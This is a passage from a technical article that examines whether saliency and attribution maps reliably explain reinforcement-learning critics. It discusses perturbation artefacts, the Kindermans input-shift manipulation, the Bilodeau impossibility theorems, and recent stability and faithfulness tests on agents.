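This is probably because the networks were not trained on any screens like these. Training corrects a network's predictions only for screens that occur during play, so its prediction for a screen covered in random pixels could be almost anything.

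The same problem affects the maps. Suppose the network predicts a value of 4.0, and 2.6 when a certain enemy is blurred, but a sensible prediction without that enemy would be 3.4. Of the measured change of 1.4, only 0.6 is due to losing the enemy, and the other 0.8 is the network's response to an unfamiliar image. The 1.4 correctly describes how the network responds to that blur but exaggerates how much the enemy matters during the game.

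Greydanus and colleagues interpret their blur as adding uncertainty about where objects are. A person might well see a blurred ball as a ball whose position is uncertain, but the network may treat it as a different object or as part of the background.

Deletion measures start with the complete screen and remove the highest-ranked pixels first, so the first few screens look fairly normal. Huber, Limmer and André left deletion out because it closely resembles how perturbation maps are made. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image to keep the altered image more realistic, but blurring isn't neutral either. In the Atari tests, maps made by blurring did better with random cover than with black. A result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of cover, or if the altered screen is one the game could have produced.

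### The same prediction with different pixel values

Saliency maps can also change when nothing important about the network or the picture has changed. Take f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2x − 6, and suppose that g receives every input with 3 added. When f receives 1, g receives 4, and both output 2 with a gradient of 2. But the gradient-times-input method gives a saliency of 2 × 1 = 2 for f and 2 × 4 = 8 for g.

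Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this problem with a full network. If every input x becomes x + m, changing the first layer's bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first was trained on pixel values from 0 to 1. The second is a copy that receives values from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift, so the activations, output and gradient stay the same. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones.

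The choice of baseline explains the difference. Gradient times input implicitly compares the input with zero, and both answers are correct for that comparison, since f(1) − f(0) = 2 and g(4) − g(0) = 8. But an input of zero represents a different picture for each function. Integrated gradients avoid the problem if the baseline shifts with the input. With a baseline of 3, the attribution for g is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, the same as for f. This matters for Atari agents too, because zero is black if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, but grey if the program subtracts the average brightness first.

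This also makes it possible to manipulate a map deliberately. If ∂ᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and sᵢ is the attribution that someone wants it to have, they can choose the shift:

mᵢ = sᵢ/∂ᵢ − xᵢ

Someone can add a shift mᵢ to each input xᵢ and adjust the network's biases to cancel it, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Wherever the gradient ∂ᵢ isn't zero, they can choose the shift so that gradient times input gives a target value sᵢ, since (xᵢ + mᵢ)∂ᵢ = sᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target for a digit image. They also added a checkerboard pattern to every image without changing the predictions, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps even with a black baseline. This manipulation requires control over both the input processing and the network's biases, so the risk is greatest when someone else supplies the network together with its explanations.

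### An impossibility theorem for attributions that add up

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a prediction into contributions from each input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such contributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

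Suppose someone wants to know how the prediction changes when one input moves by up to δ from its current value, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "it goes up" and "it goes down". The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously over that range and that the baseline includes values outside it. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave in either way within the range and to follow straight lines outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

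Sensitivity and specificity here are the worst-case probabilities of giving the correct answer, one for the models where the input raises the prediction and the other for the models where it lowers it. The theorem states that for any rule that turns the contribution into an answer:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

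An example with a single input shows why. Let x be the distance to an enemy, currently 5, with a baseline of 0. Critic A predicts V = 0.1x. Critic B's prediction rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 4, then falls in a straight line to 0.4 at x = 6. Both predict 0.5 at x = 5 and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires the contribution of x to be 0.5 for both. But moving the enemy slightly further away raises critic A's prediction and lowers critic B's. If a rule answers "up" with probability p when the contribution is 0.5, it is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, which add up to 1. The same argument works with more inputs if the models depend on only one of them, because linearity gives the others a contribution of zero.

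The theorem applies to pixel attributions for critics as well as classifiers. It doesn't cover the conditional Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues prefer, because these values can assign a contribution to an input the network ignores, which breaks linearity.

A worst-case result doesn't rule out that the methods usually work. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the contributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was much better than guessing on the images.

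The image experiments were particularly difficult because they tested single pixels, which usually have little effect on their own. An object in a game covers many pixels, so these results may understate how well saliency maps support claims about objects. The theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

### What a specific question makes possible

The theorem applies to people who see only the contributions. Anyone who can run the critic could move the enemy from 5 to 5.5 and look at the new prediction. For very small changes the gradient is enough, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to an input.

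For larger changes, they calculate how many times someone needs to run the model. Suppose the prediction can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the input, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. If it does, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, because it can't return any faster. Testing n random points finds the change with probability:

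1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs find it 92% of the time. If L is 100, it takes about 575 runs to reach 90%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that can change at once. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs with L = 1.

This would be impractical for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari network if each could change freely, but a question about a particular object is much narrower. Two runs, with and without a bunker, are enough to find out whether deleting it lowers the prediction on one screen.

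### When several networks fit equally well

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models may use such inputs differently. In the earlier CoinRun example, the coin and the wall always appear together, so one network might rely mostly on the coin and another mostly on the wall. A faithful ranking has to put the coin first for one network and the wall first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking has to order every pair of inputs, so it can't leave the coin and the wall tied. A computer has checked the four-line proof.

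Giving up stability is the sensible choice when explaining a single trained critic. The theorem matters more for general claims, such as "agents trained with PPO rely on the coin". A map of one agent can't support such a claim, because retraining might produce an agent that relies on the wall.

### Recent evidence from agents

Recent experiments on agents also show that different maps can score equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the highest-ranked location changed the network's next decision in about 47–52% of steps. Averaged over six versions of the network, the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were within 2 percentage points of one another on this measure. Yet they disagreed about which kinds of information mattered most, and a score based on the top location can't settle that disagreement.

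The same study ran a version of the weight test. Instead of comparing maps, it compared how much the highest-ranked location mattered in trained and untrained networks:

| Network | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ATT | 47% | 27% |
| UniMP | 49% | 12% |
| UniMP-MoE | 47% | 14% |

This avoids the SSIM problem because noise alone doesn't improve a map's score. But it shows only that the maps identify something that matters more in a trained network, not whether they rank the other locations correctly.

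Stability isn't a good substitute for faithfulness either, because a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tests the stability of saliency maps for robot-control models by adding noise to irrelevant parts of the image and measuring how similar the maps remain, where 1 means identical. Its own method scored 0.995, compared with 0.959 for maps based on the model's attention and 0.999 for maps based on the size of the model's internal vectors.

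Beylier and colleagues found more useful agreement between methods. All four saliency methods they tried showed that DQNs came to rely heavily on the bricks in Breakout, and that rewarding the second ball in Pong shifted relevance towards it, although the exact percentages differed. Comparing saliency maps of the same screens throughout training is also a natural version of the weight test, since the agent starts with random weights. A method that only traced edges would show no change during training.

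None of these studies could compare its maps with a known correct answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* offers a way to do this for the console itself. An earlier experiment by Jonas and Kording motivated the paper. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari 2600. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the processor works.

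In the rebuilt console, reading memory address a is a weighted sum in which the byte at a has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. The gradient of that step therefore identifies exactly the byte the program read. Researchers can compare a saliency map of the console with the known program to check whether the map finds the right bytes. So far the paper has demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. Some steps, such as the program's branches, have no useful gradient, so the console substitutes the gradient of a smoother version, and a wrong map could come from this substitute rather than the saliency method. Success on the console also wouldn't guarantee success on a critic, whose weights come from training rather than from a readable program.
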